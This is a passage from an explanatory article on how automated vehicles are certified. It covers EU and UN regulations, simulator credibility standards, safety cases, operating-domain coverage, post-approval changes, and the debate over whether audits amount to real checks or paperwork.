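Here v is the closing speed, b is the maximum deceleration, r is the time the car takes to start braking and q is the time it takes to reach full braking. Multiplying by v gives the distance the car needs, which is v²/(2b) for braking plus the distance it covers while the brakes respond. For an ordinary car, the regulation sets b at 6 m/s², r at 0.1 seconds and q at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or 27 m.

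Even this rule assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.61, the minimum needed to brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4 (an invented figure), the same calculation gives 2.4 seconds. The regulation applies the shorter limit in all environmental conditions, so on such a road the car would have to drive more slowly or steer around the other vehicle.

A perfect score is weak evidence if the developers knew the cases in advance. Suppose the software fails 30 of 1,000 simulated cases, and the developers change it until it passes them all. If half of the fixes work only in the exact case that prompted them, the failure rate in new cases of the same kind falls only from 3 to 1.5 per cent. The test is fairer if somebody else chooses the cases. For the physical tests under the EU regulation, the approval authority "shall define different combinations of test parameters", such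 as the car's speed and the curve of the lane.

### Cases that represent the operating domain

The developer also has to show which conditions occur in the operating domain, how often, and which of them the tests covered. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers derive their scenarios from an analysis of roads, weather, other road users and operating restrictions. They must support their assumptions with evidence such as recorded driving and accident data. For critical scenarios, the values they test "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases".

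A claim of full coverage can mean that the tests included every value of each condition, or that they included every combination of values. If a domain has ten conditions with five possible values each, five tests can include every value, but testing every combination would take almost 10 million. The collision between the Waymo car and the utility pole required a combination of four conditions, so tests of each condition separately could have missed it.

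Developers also can't list a situation that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sunlight. Under the standard, developers first reduce the hazards they know about, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU regulation covers similar hazards as "operational safety" and requires its assessors to be competent in an earlier version of the ISO standard.

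A search can't prove that every hazard has been found, but it can put an upper limit on how often new ones appear. If 1,000 randomly chosen hours of driving reveal no new kind of hazard, such hazards probably turn up less than once in 330 hours. Most of these hazards won't kill anybody, but the limit is still far above a rate of one death in 10 million hours.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. The developer has to address long lists of possible hazards and omissions, and an independent assessor reviews the result. The standard doesn't specify how many tests or miles are enough.

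In the EU, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operating domain, and the authority runs only tests within them. A manufacturer can therefore avoid a difficult test, for example by excluding snow. But the car must then detect that it is snowing and stop safely, and Hodge and colleagues warn that recognising the edge of a domain is not simple in complex surroundings.

### A simulator that is accurate where it matters

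Evidence of a simulator's accuracy comes from paired trials and from sensitivity analysis, in which engineers change one parameter at a time to see which affect the result. For the cart that brakes 36 cm from the packing station, a small change in friction determines whether it hits the station, so engineers should measure friction first.

Developers most need simulation for events that are too rare or dangerous to test, but they have the fewest real measurements of those events. The EU regulation allows simulation particularly for scenarios that are "difficult on a test track or in real driving conditions". It also requires enough comparisons for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Comparisons inside that scope can make this plausible but can't demonstrate it.

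NASA had a fatal case of such extrapolation. During the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, engineers estimated the damage from a piece of foam with a program based on tests of pieces hundreds of times smaller. NASA later issued NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations. Its original credibility scale, from 2008, rates eight factors from 0 to 4:

- verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly)
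- validation (whether the results match reality)
- the origin of the input data
- the uncertainty of the results
- their sensitivity to changes in the inputs
- the model's record in earlier use
- the management of the model
- the qualifications of the people involved

The scale shows where the evidence is weak, but decision-makers must still decide which scores are good enough. A simulator with flawless code could score 4 for verification and still score 0 for validation if nobody has compared its results with the real world.

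The EU regulation covers many of the same topics. Manufacturers must store every version of the simulator they use for certification, trace its data, identify its most critical parameters and estimate how uncertain its results are. They must then add safety margins to allow for that uncertainty.

Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from pedestrians, and paired trials show that the errors in simulated distance are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the simulated distance is 1.82 m, there is a 5 per cent chance that the real distance is less than 1 m, so the manufacturer might accept only runs above 1.82 m. The regulation doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In one track test by Fremont and colleagues, the real distance was almost 4 m shorter than the simulated one, so a margin of 0.82 m would not have been enough.

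The regulation also sets no figure for how closely simulated and real results must agree. It states, "The requirement for the correlation threshold is defined during the M&S analysis." The manufacturer does this modelling and simulation (M&S) analysis and must justify the threshold. By contrast, the regulation does set the limit for avoiding a collision, at 1.64 seconds, and a simulator may be used to test compliance with it.

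Maps and databases need evidence of accuracy too. RTCA DO-200B, an aviation standard, covers how companies process navigation data before it reaches an aircraft. Its requirements include accuracy (values are close enough to the truth), completeness (nothing the user needs is missing), traceability (staff can follow each value back to its source) and timeliness (the data is current when used).

But careful processing preserves any errors in the original data. An accuracy requirement also would not have exposed the confusion between the two beacons called R on flight 965, because their recorded positions were correct.

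### Changes after the tests

Version records, dated surveys and monitoring during use can support a developer's claim that nothing has changed. But version records cover only changes made to the system. A road crew can repaint a junction without changing any software, and ispace moved its landing site without changing the software's assumptions about altitude.

Aviation partly avoids this problem by updating navigation databases every 28 days, whether or not a particular user knows of a change. The EU regulation instead sets different requirements for different changes. In the text adopted in August 2022, which the EU has since amended, they are as follows:

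| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensors or their mounting | The manufacturer notifies the authority, and the change is subject to further assessment |
| Software | The manufacturer follows UN rules on updates and changes the software's identification if an update alters a function the regulation covers |
| Safety management | The manufacturer reports relevant changes, and the authority decides whether new checks are necessary |
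| Simulator | The manufacturer documents each release, but may reuse results from earlier assessments |
| Operating area | The certificate lists areas where the manufacturer has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic rules |
| Map data | No separate requirement for a new check |

The regulation mentions maps in the description of the system and map data in a rule about modifications for testing. Manufacturers have a general duty to keep the vehicle safe throughout its life. That duty should cover the map, but manufacturers decide how and when to check it. Some map updates may also fall under the software rules. In the US, by contrast, Waymo named its map as a separate component in the 2024 recall, but only after a car hit a pole.

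German law is stricter about a change of site. In addition to approving the vehicle, the authorities approve each operating area after comparing its conditions with what the vehicle can handle. A company that expands into a new district therefore needs a new approval.

UL 4600 requires the developer to keep the safety case up to date and monitor measurements that would reveal a false assumption. For example, a developer who assumed that fewer than 1 per cent of trips would meet an unmapped closure could count the closures the cars report. The EU regulation also requires monitoring, and manufacturers must report serious accidents without delay and trips outside the operating domain within a month, and submit a general report every year. Such reports can reveal a change that nobody anticipated, but only after a vehicle has encountered it.

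### The UN regulation in late 2026

The UN regulation on automated driving systems was not yet in force in early December 2026. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted it on 24 June. The United Nations (2026) then notified members of the treaty behind it of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. Under the treaty, the regulation counts as adopted six months after that notification unless more than a fifth of the members object.

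The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the membership at 62, so 13 objections would block the regulation. That many objections seems unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June and all of them agreed. A UN official expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, which fits the date of the notification. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would enter into force in roughly one month, which is too early to fit that date.

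The US, Canada and China don't belong to this treaty, but they voted for the same rules under a second agreement. That agreement doesn't make the rules national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of them, and to explain in writing if it can't.

Simulation is one of three accepted kinds of test, along with track tests and real-world trials. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January 2026 draft requires manufacturers to show that all three are credible and to submit a safety case, and authorities audit their safety management. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* adds that manufacturers must prove that their scenarios cover the operating domain and can't use miles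 driven as proof. Foretellix has a commercial interest in this interpretation.

Regulators have not yet agreed on what credibility means in practice. In May 2026, participants at a workshop discussed using the new regulation's provisions on virtual testing in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills among the points still to be agreed.

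The new regulation could make it easier to move a vehicle to a new site. Under the treaty, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls, according to The Korea Herald. The original safety case would then have to cover the roads, signs and driving habits of every country where the vehicle operates, unless national rules on its use require more.

### Real checks or paperwork

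The UN regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", a Japanese official explained in a session covered by GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The main dispute about such rules is whether this is a strength or a weakness.

Supporters of safety cases and audits can argue that a fixed test is easy to prepare for and quickly goes out of date. A car that passes 50 published scenarios may still fail in another. In a safety case, the manufacturer must state its assumptions, which an assessor can then challenge. An audit also examines the process that will produce every later software update. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the regulation, told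 AFP that it is "not a compromise on safety".

Under the EU regulation, the authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on the track and the road, and approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority also makes spot checks to confirm that the manufacturer has built what the documents describe. The European Commission (2025) added guidance on the tests that authorities carry out.

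The opposing argument is that the manufacturer controls most of the evidence. The manufacturer sets the operating domain, the acceptance criteria and the accuracy threshold for its simulator, and it writes the argument that the vehicle is safe. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" for the manufacturer's about the simulation team's expertise. When the authority reviews the simulator, it "shall assess the documentation provided by the manufacturer and may carry out physical tests", so it can approve a simulator without testing it.

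A safety case can also fail as a check on safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and become a paperwork exercise, because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent adviser was involved but did not prevent this.

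The authority runs too few tests of its own to establish whether a car is safe enough. If a car passes 100 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Such tests can show that a car doesn't match its documents, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it meets a target of one death in 10 million hours. For that evidence, the authority has to rely on the simulator, the safety case and later reports from the road.

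The critics' case is therefore strongest on the simulator, because a real check of it would cost little by comparison. The authority could pick 30 of the manufacturer's simulated cases at random and repeat them on a track. If the simulator wrongly passed 10 per cent of cases, this check would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of those errors. It would miss rare errors and leave out cases too dangerous to repeat, but it would expose a simulator that often passes cases it should fail.

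In April 2026, SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed a change to the UN rules that would let assessors identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Assessors could also vary the scenarios that the manufacturer had already tested, which would show whether the car passes only the cases its developers prepared for.
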